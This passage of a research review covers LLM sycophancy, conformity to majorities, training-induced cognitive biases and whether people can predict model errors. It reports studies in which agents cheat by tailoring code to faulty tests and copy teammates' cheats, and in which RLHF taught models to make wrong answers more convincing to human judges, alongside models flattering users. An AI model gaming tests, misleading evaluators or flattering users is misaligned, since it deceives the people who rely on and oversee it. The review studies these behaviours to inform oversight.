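Preference training, which uses comparisons between answers, raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of test and model family, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The large rise in flattery came earlier, during instruction tuning. On the opinion test, where chance agreement is 50%, the pretrained models already agreed over 70% of the time.

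The first row seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, since the pretrained models gave way most. The type of challenge may explain this. Yang and colleagues used increasingly strong rebuttals, the strongest of which included a justification and a citation, whereas Yao and colleagues objected without giving a reason. A model that has learned to trust authoritative claims might yield to a citation but not to "are you sure?". Yang and colleagues also didn't adjust for how firmly each model held its answer.

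Their results also don't rule out human ratings as a cause. Developers often use answers from existing chatbots as examples for instruction tuning, so one model can learn by imitation the agreement that raters rewarded in another. The models were also small, with three to eight billion parameters, and larger commercial models may respond differently to preference training. The evidence best supports the view that models start deferring to stated claims in pretraining and learn to give way to bare objections in later training. It is still unclear how much of the later effect comes from examples and how much from ratings.

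### Approval compared with human advice

A model can also flatter users by approving of what they did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with people on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The human answers came from Reddit users and professional advice columnists. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a version of Claude, all from 2025 or earlier.

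The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The difference is in percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model with its distance from a human rate of 39%, and The Decoder also reported the differences in points. On the advice requests, the average distance was 48 points. A table in the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives rates of 77% to 94% for the models, with an average of 87%, so the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

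Cheng and colleagues used two other sets of prompts. One had 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and in every case the community had judged that the writer had. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The other set had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. The headline figure of 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, although the 47 has no human comparison.

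For the advice requests and harmful actions, these rates leave out answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. On the advice requests, those made up 68% of the human answers and 57% to 86% of the models' answers, depending on the model. Out of all answers to the advice requests, people explicitly approved in 12% and the models in 11% to 40%. Most models still approved more often than people did, but the two least approving models approved about as often.

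The models were clearly not reproducing the usual advice on Reddit, but they could still have been copying human politeness. Strangers on a forum have no friendship to protect, so they may be blunter than people are in person.

#### Effects on users

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

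Participants in the third experiment who got the approving chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair. Participants rated approving replies as better and said they were more likely to return for similar advice. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, participants who thought a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but approval influenced both groups about equally.

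None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so disapproving replies may account for part of the difference by making people feel more at fault. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong. But the preference for approval matters for training regardless of its effect on the conflict, because raters may share it.

### Biased messages from users

A user can also reason in a biased way without asking for agreement, and the model might pick up that bias. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* tested this for nine biases in eight older models by comparing their answers after a biased message, a neutral message and no message.

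Most of the effect came from the presence of a message, whatever its content. A neutral message raised the average size of the bias in seven of the eight models, by 0.02 to 0.09. In six models, a biased message produced slightly less bias than a neutral one. A message showing a particular bias induced that bias no more than messages showing other biases did. Anchoring and confirmation bias hardly changed with the content of the message, while optimism about how long plans will take rose in every model. The scores measure the size of a bias but not its direction, so some of the rise may be extra scatter in the answers.

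Users do more harm when their bias points to a particular answer. In *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, Sun and Kok (2024) added misleading sentences to the end of two-option questions and found that accuracy fell in all four models they tested, including GPT-4. This fits Xiao and Yu's results with wrong suggestions. A user who tends to look for confirmation may tell the model which answer she hopes for, even if the model doesn't necessarily pick up her habit of seeking confirmation.

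### What deference costs a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 yes-or-no cases, gets 30 wrong, and asks a model for a second opinion on each. When the model answers independently, it is right 80% of the time, both on the cases she gets wrong and on the rest, so it contradicts 24 of her 30 errors. If she states her own view first and the model repeats it half the time, it contradicts only 12.

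| Outcome | Independent model | Model that defers half the time |
|---|---|---|
| She is wrong, model contradicts her | 24 | 12 |
| She is wrong, model agrees | 6 | 18 |
| She is right, model agrees | 56 | 63 |
| She is right, model contradicts her | 14 | 7 |

The model's accuracy falls only from 80% to 75%, because deferring to the reviewer also prevents some errors on cases the reviewer gets right. Testing accuracy alone would understate the damage. As with a shared bias, the reviewer and the model agree more often, on 81 cases instead of 62. But a larger share of the answers they agree on is wrong, 22% instead of 10%.

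### Following a majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line in length. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them on about a third of those rounds. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that participants answered wrongly 2.8% of the time when one person contradicted them, 12.8% when two did and 33.3% when three did, and that adding more people made little difference.

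Psychologists distinguish between informational influence, where a person goes along with a group because she treats its answers as evidence, and normative influence, where she does so to fit in or avoid disapproval. Asch's experiment is famous because the lengths of the lines were so easy to judge that other people's answers should hardly have mattered as evidence.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models seven identical wrong answers to questions the models had got right on their own. The models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials, compared with about 32% for Asch's participants. When they had to explain their reasoning first, the rate fell to 6.7%. Like people, they conformed most on tasks they found hard. The comparison with people is loose, because most of the tasks were exam questions or logic puzzles, and the one line-judging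 task used lines made of typed characters.

The models also showed some human patterns only in part. Soffer and colleagues gave the model and the other participants group labels, such as "Group Blue". Conformity averaged 16.7% when the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when it belonged to another group. In an earlier experiment with people, the rates were 58% and 8%. Asch had found that one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity among people to about 5.5%. When the models' own group was wrong, an ally from that group barely changed conformity (16.4%), and an ally from the other group raised it to 21.4%.

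Newer models also move towards a group's answer, but only if they find it plausible. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model was asked 100 times to fill a blank in a sentence, such as a missing word for the kind of destruction a rainforest suffered. The model then chose between candidate words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all chosen its less preferred word.

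With ten participants, the group's word gained an average of 49 percentage points if the model had often used it itself. This gain ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. A word the model had never used gained 30 points if it was close in meaning to the model's favourite, and nothing if it was far off. Several words were acceptable in each sentence, so a switch wasn't necessarily a mistake. Unlike Asch's participants, who sometimes gave answers they could see were wrong, the models didn't move towards distant words.

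This looks like informational influence, but other experiments found something closer to normative influence. In Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, six models voted on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that others preferred the other. Four models sided with the others more often when their votes would be public under their names, and five did so more often when the vote would affect a later evaluation. The choice had no correct answer, so public voting gave the model no new evidence about the fruit.

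The models had no reputation to lose either. They may have learned from human text how people vote when others are watching, or taken the mention of evaluation as a hint about which answer was expected. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that calling a group "experts" mattered more than its size, and suggests that models have learned to treat that label as strong evidence. This resembles the ranking of sources that Yao and colleagues found in pretrained models, so pretraining may account for some conformity. The majority experiments can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training, because they mostly used finished chatbots.

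### Cheating that spreads among agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to see whether they learn to cheat from each other. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code or report the fault, but the only way to pass was to write code tailored to the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

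In Vaid's experiments, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, marked accepted or rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model and both open models tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

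This is conformity in the broad sense of matching what others do. Some of the results also suggest social influence. Agents cheated more when more cheats had been accepted. They copied a cheat in all 84 cases when it appeared as a teammate's, and in 72 of 84 when the same code appeared as their own earlier attempt.

Other results suggest that the agents were responding to permission. Among agents with no teammates, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents in teams who had an empty record and did not read that sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated. Agents were also more likely to copy the cheat when it was marked as accepted. But the record also gave them a working method, and most agents copied the cheat even when it had no label. A direct social appeal made almost no difference. When the cheating teammate recommended the cheat in a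 chat message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message.

Asch's participants gained only agreement with the group by giving its answer, whereas Vaid's agents gained a way to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly. Vaid's experiments are therefore strong evidence that bad behaviour spreads, but weak evidence that agents feel anything like pressure to fit in.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated, so a reviewer should probably remove a rejected cheat from the record as well as mark it. Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents with no labels, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

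Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings. However, 82% still cheated when the warning came after the cheat had been recorded as accepted.

### Attempts to reduce sycophancy

Developers can change the rewards, for example by adding the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, which would stop RLHF from making a model more sycophantic than it already was. The penalty might have helped with the GPT-4o update, where a new reward seems to have caused the sycophancy. It would do much less for the models that Yang and colleagues tested, which were about as sycophantic before preference training as after it.

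Changing the training examples could reduce sycophancy at an earlier stage. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei and colleagues gave models extra training on examples where the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. The models then followed users' opinions less on new prompts. Yang and colleagues also found, in each of their models, a pattern of internal activity that they could strengthen or weaken to change how sycophantic the model was. To trace the source of sycophancy, they used the pattern to score training data, and the highest-scoring datasets all came from instruction tuning. They recommend filtering such data but didn't test whether this reduces sycophancy.

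Prompt instructions can help without retraining. When Xiao and Yu told the GPT-5.6 models to search for opposing evidence, the models recovered 30 to 40 points of accuracy. Soffer and colleagues halved conformity by asking models for reasoning, but they cite other work in which reasoning made models less willing to accept a correct majority, or more sycophantic towards users.

The simplest precaution is to keep the model from seeing the opinion it might copy. In the example with 100 cases, the reviewer could get the model's answer before telling it her own, and it would again contradict 24 of her errors. Soffer and colleagues recommend the same for groups of agents, which should each answer before seeing the others' answers. This is harder when the user's side is part of the question, as in a personal dispute. The user can then retell the dispute from the other person's point of view in a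 new conversation. If the model clears both sides of blame, it has contradicted itself. One of the datasets Yang and colleagues describe uses such pairs of accounts.

A model that resists one kind of pressure may still yield to another. Claude Opus 5.5 ignored every accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments, but the group's choice of word moved it by 33 points. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A developer who tests only one behaviour could easily miss the others.

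A model can also resist too much, because users are sometimes right. Training that only makes a model hold its answers more firmly will reduce the number it abandons under pressure, but will also make its mistakes harder to correct. Some tests therefore count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. An overseer needs a model that abandons fewer correct answers but still corrects itself when she points out a real error.

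## Where the biases come from and what training and prompting change

A model might follow an anchor because the people who wrote its training text did, or because the people who rated its answers preferred the anchored ones. The answers are the same in both cases, but a model that learned the bias from ratings is harder to oversee. Training text contains many mistakes that a careful reader would notice, so reviewers may catch a bias copied from it. Human raters have already failed to catch a bias that comes from their ratings, and later reviewers probably judge much as they did.

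### Two routes into a model

A language model can learn framing bias in pretraining by predicting text from people who show it. Suppose that people who read "90% of patients survive this operation" usually write that they would have it, while people who read "10% of patients die" usually hesitate. The model predicts such text better if it gives "yes" a higher probability after the first sentence than after the second. When a user later asks about an operation, the model is then more likely to answer "yes" if the user mentions the survival rate than if they mention the death rate. The model also learns good reasoning from text in this way, so its answer depends partly on which passages the prompt resembles.

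The other source of these biases is people's ratings of answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between what developers want, such as a correct answer, what people approve of when they have limited time, and the reward used in training. That reward usually comes from a reward model trained to predict people's ratings, because having a person rate every answer would cost too much. Raters tend to approve of assertive or long answers, so the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and training makes the language model produce more of them.

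Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hedged right one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A standard reward model then scores the wrong answer higher by the logarithm of those odds. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues use, training multiplies the model's odds of giving the wrong answer over the right one by 1.5^β, where β is how hard training pushes for reward. If the two answers were equally likely at first and β is 5, the wrong one becomes 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times as likely as the right one.

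### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with versions that had received further training. One test was for the certainty effect, the preference for a sure thing over a gamble with a higher average payoff. People tend to prefer a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. But when both chances are a quarter as large, they tend to prefer the 20% chance of $4,000 to the 25% chance of $3,000.

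Another test measured belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" sounds right but is invalid. The control questions used made-up words such as "zint" and "thade", which a model can have no beliefs about. The belief scores below show how much more often a model judged correctly when believability pointed to the right answer than when the words were made up.

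| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, with RLHF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

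All the bias scores rose with further training. Among the GPT models, accuracy on the logic problems rose along with the bias. A low bias score in a pretrained model doesn't necessarily mean sound judgement, because a model that ignores the options can't be swayed by how attractive they look. In a separate test with product choices, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was.

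Mistral may also have had the certainty effect before instruction tuning. When Itzhak and colleagues showed the pretrained version a few unrelated questions with answers, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. The other pretrained models stayed close to zero. The evidence about RLHF is thin because it rests on one pair of OpenAI models that may have differed in other ways.

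### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped instruction data between two models to test whether the data creates biases or only brings them out. OLMo-7B had originally been tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5-11B on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers tuned each pretrained model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting values and the order of the examples. They then measured 32 biases in the 12 resulting models, using Malberg and colleagues' tests for 30 of the biases.

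If the biases came from the instruction data, models tuned on the same data should have similar scores. If they came from pretraining, models with the same pretraining should. To compare the two groupings, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and calculated a silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a model's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the other group. A value near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a value near 0 means they overlap. The average was 0.104 when the models were grouped by pretraining, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 when grouped at random.

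Pretraining therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is still low. Models with the same pretraining were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different pretraining. Chance explains some of the remaining variation. Three OLMo models tuned on identical data scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 on status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. An overseer who has tested one version of a model can't assume that a retrained version will have the same biases, even if the developer used the same data.

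The next table gives scores for the certainty effect and for belief bias on valid arguments. Scores for the swapped and unswapped models are averages over three seeds.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| OLMo tuned on Flan | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| OLMo, developers' tuned version | −0.13 | −0.32 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | −0.03 |
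| T5 tuned on Flan | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| T5 tuned on Tulu-2 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| T5, developers' tuned version | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The direction of belief bias depended on pretraining. All six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever data they were tuned on. The certainty effect was much less consistent, with positive and negative scores in both families. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that appears only after tuning, which would explain why their earlier study found so little bias in pretrained models. Both models' belief scores were close to zero before tuning, so testing a pretrained model may not reveal the direction of its biases after tuning.

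To save money, the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. T5's belief score reached only 0.10, compared with 0.50 in the developers' version, so the experiment may understate the effect of instruction data. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the effect of "pretraining" may not come only from the text. A check on six fully tuned models built on Llama 2 and Mistral, which are the same size, gave a similar result (0.096 for pretraining and 0.014 for instruction data). All these models are small and old. The experiment also compared only pretraining with instruction data, so it provides little evidence about the effect of training on ratings.

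Vo and colleagues also followed a newer model, Olmo-3-7B, through its later training. They measured arbitrary favourites, such as the Monarch butterfly, rather than errors of judgement. The model had favourites that survived rewording on 9.8% of questions after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of training. Favourites that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 25.0% with instruction tuning, and to 38.9% by the end. Pretraining seems to have produced most of the stable favourites, while later training added many that depended on the wording.

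Other preferences develop later in training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) examined 14 models' attitudes to countries such as China and France, and traced the bias to post-training. We therefore can't reliably infer the origin of one kind of bias from the origin of another.

### Whether training on approval makes errors harder to see

Wen and colleagues used human judges to test the effects of training on ratings. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. They then applied RLHF to both and had people judge answers from before and after it, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students who could program judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more money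 for correct verdicts.

For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and one from general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | After RLHF | Judges' error rate, before RLHF | After RLHF |
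|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The story model backed its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people look for first. In one example, a faulty program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the version from before RLHF. The selection argument predicts these kinds of errors.

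However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious problems in the code for the story experiment. The code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, and in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model was given none of the story. Because the language model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers against the story, training could do little except make the arguments sound better.

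Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but they restored the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason in writing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. According to Wen, the reward model had no story because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help.

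Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment. The original code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the answers, which may explain some of the unreadable programs. But the programming reward came from running real tests, so that result is less damaged than the others. They don't dispute that training for approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

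The experiments therefore support a narrower claim, that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward can't distinguish them from right ones. If the reward couldn't do this because someone forgot to supply the story containing the answer, that would be a fault in the training set-up. But on the fuzzy research tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, nobody has the missing information. Where there was an answer key, Wen and colleagues also rewarded correctness directly, and the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled judges far less often.

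### Instructions that reduce bias

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy, but a role prompt and an instruction to restate the anchor both had small effects in the tests of judgement biases. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) compared further instructions on pairs of software dilemmas. One version in each pair added a biasing cue, such as a mention of an earlier success, and a logic program checked that the right decision stayed the same. The table shows how often the models' decisions changed between versions, across eight biases and six inexpensive models.

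| Instruction | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| Reason step by step | 16.1% |
| Explain why the decision might be biased | 13.3% |
| Don't be influenced by cognitive bias | 10.3% |
| You are an unbiased software engineer | 10.2% |
| Both of the previous two | 8.3% |
| Describe the relevant best practices, then use them to decide | 7.2% |
| Best practices and the warning about bias | 6.3% |

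The warnings produced no statistically significant improvement on any one of the eight biases, while the last instruction produced one on six. Sovrano and colleagues argue that a dilemma leaves most of the rules for solving it unstated, and that a biasing cue gives the model a shortcut past them. On this account, stating the rules removes the shortcut.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was, did not improve and sometimes got worse. If the prompt reveals how a project turned out, the model may choose best practices that justify the result. The model did better when the researchers supplied the rules. On the hardest quarter of the dilemmas, the share of changed decisions fell from 17.0% to 12.2%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

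The method worked for most of the biases and all but the hardest dilemmas, but the gains were not significant in every model, and all the dilemmas came from software engineering. It might work in other fields with agreed rules, such as accounting. It is less clear what rules a model would recite before choosing between a certain $3,000 and a gamble.

Warnings can also reduce one type of bias and worsen another. In *CogBias*, debiasing prompts raised models' scores for ignoring the order of options by 40.5 points out of 100, but lowered their accuracy on judgement tasks by 4.4 points. An instruction to ignore order specifies exactly what to disregard, but to correct for anchoring or sunk costs, a model has to work out what its answer would have been without the biasing detail.

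Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, found a similar problem with averages. Existing debiasing prompts made eight models less prejudiced overall, but often left a gap between positively and negatively worded questions. The paper's method has the model consider the opposite wording, write guidelines for a fair answer and then revise its first answer. This cut the gap by 92% on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. However, the correct answer to all the BBQ questions they used was "unknown", so a model could close the gap by declining to choose, which wouldn't help a patient who needs a recommendation about surgery. Considering the surgery in terms of both survival and death might still help, but Lim and colleagues tested the method only on fairness.

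Another remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's in the prompt. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that this reduced models' overconfidence and improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, by up to 26%. It also narrowed the gap between pretrained and instruction-tuned models. An overseer could use the resulting confidence to decide which answers to check, but the answers themselves would be no less biased.

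### Changing the model

Developers can also alter a model's internal activity while it is answering. *CogBias* identified patterns of activity that distinguished prompts encouraging a bias from prompts discouraging it, then subtracted those patterns. This cut biased responses by 26% to 32%. A Llama model lost almost none of its general ability, but correcting a Qwen model's judgement biases lowered its scores on other tests by up to 19 percentage points.

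The procedure worked about equally well on both models, but the patterns it found were almost unrelated (their average similarity was 0.01, where 1 means identical). A developer would therefore have to find the pattern again for each model.

Further fine-tuning removes some biases too. Vo and colleagues used it to make Olmo-3-7B's arbitrary choices more varied. The share of questions on which the model had a stable favourite fell by 4.5 percentage points, and the share on which it had a fragile favourite fell by 10.3. They conclude that stable favourites are harder to remove. But if the shares started at the 10.8% and 25.0% measured after instruction tuning, fine-tuning removed about two-fifths of each kind. The difference is clearer with their prompt-based method, which lowered the shares by 1.6 and 5.8 points.

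Itzhak and colleagues recommend intervening in pretraining, for example by removing text that teaches a bias. They didn't test this, because training models from scratch is expensive. Later training might also undo a correction made in pretraining. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traced the internal connections through which an anchor affects a model's answer. Low and high anchors worked through mostly the same connections, so one correction might fix both. But the connections found in a pretrained model carried over less well to its instruction-tuned version, so a developer who corrects anchoring before instruction tuning would need to test for it again afterwards. That test would need to do more than count wrong answers, because an anchor can move a model closer to the wrong option without changing its final choice.

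## Whether people can predict where a model will go wrong

Prompting and training leave many biases in place, so an overseer still has to predict where a model will go wrong. On the optimistic view, she can do this from her knowledge of people. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows why predictable errors matter, using six imaginary self-driving systems that perform equally well on average. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog gets thicker, so a passenger can decide when to use them. Others fail in patterns too complicated to describe, so their passengers can't tell when to avoid them.

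### Generalising from one answer

People often judge a model from a few of its answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer others correctly. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such examples across 79 tasks, on subjects ranging from law to arithmetic.

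When Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random, participants usually didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs in which the first answer would change people's minds, and used more of those as the survey went on. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, the final version correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

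These inferences may work for people but can fail for models. After Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions a group of footballers were playing, participants became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that one wrong. They also expected a model that could calculate an economic quantity to be able to do basic arithmetic, but it couldn't.

To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate b, the chance people would give a model of answering a question correctly after seeing one other answer. Each question then scored

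b if the model was right, and α × (1 − b) if it was wrong,

where α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. They divided the total by the highest total possible for that model, so perfect foresight would score 1. A user for whom α is 99 should rely on an answer only if she is at least 99% sure of it, because the break-even point is α / (1 + α). The table shows scores for five of the models.

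| Model | Relies on it when 50% sure | When 90% sure | When 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence. People see a strong model answer one question well and trust it with others it can't answer.

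The reversal is weak evidence. It appears only at the strictest thresholds, where the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scores also don't count errors. GPT-4 answered more questions correctly, so its users might still have seen fewer mistakes in total.

A more reliable result is that people did badly with every model. Giving every answer a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 at any threshold, and people scored well below that for all eight models at thresholds of 90% and above. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight is on wrong answers, so a score of 0.38 means that people gave those answers roughly a 62% chance of being right. These scores use BERT's estimates of what people believed after a single answer, and people might predict better with more experience. All eight models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence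 of how well people would predict a current one.

### Difficulty as a guide

A reviewer who knows nothing about a model can still guess that it will fail more often on hard questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, using addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data. The researchers asked people how hard they found the questions, then used the answers to place every question on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means that people expect everyone to fail.

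In nearly every model and task, accuracy fell as questions got harder for people. But no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe users who have seen a model add 50-digit numbers and then watch it fail at "Add 3913 and 92". Newer models were also less likely than early ones to decline to answer, and more often gave plausible wrong answers instead.

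Newer models have replaced all of these too, and the study left out reasoning models and models that use tools. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these are anecdotes, and the models are also out of date.

More recently, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, could predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. Both also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts were right on about 5% of the tasks they rated least feasible and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

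The experts' ratings also predicted the models' accuracy, which was higher on tasks the experts considered easier or more feasible. An overseer would therefore do better to ask an expert, rather than the model, which predictions to trust. However, the experts rated the tasks while answering the questions themselves, and a reviewer who has to attempt each task before rating it saves little time.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) also found that models were poor at rating the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. They could identify the very hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring to a problem lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, with the largest drops on problems the models considered easy. An overseer who checked only the answers to problems a model considered difficult would therefore miss many of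 the errors caused by red herrings.

Models may contain better information about difficulty than their answers show. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, used the internal activity of 60 models to estimate how hard people find a problem. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the estimates had a correlation of about 0.88 with human difficulty. Difficulty measured by models' own performance was much harder to estimate.

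Human difficulty seems to be a much worse guide to model errors across different kinds of task. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests this, because its order of difficulty for models was nearly the reverse of the order for people. Zhou and colleagues also limit their claim to questions within a given task. A model is more likely to get a long sum wrong than a short one, but counting mugs isn't necessarily safer than either, even though people find it easier.

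### Why reviewers accept answers they have reason to doubt

In a second study, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' outputs and asked them to mark each as correct, incorrect, a non-answer or "unsure". Participants recognised which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more answers as difficulty rose, even though the models made more errors. They reliably caught errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

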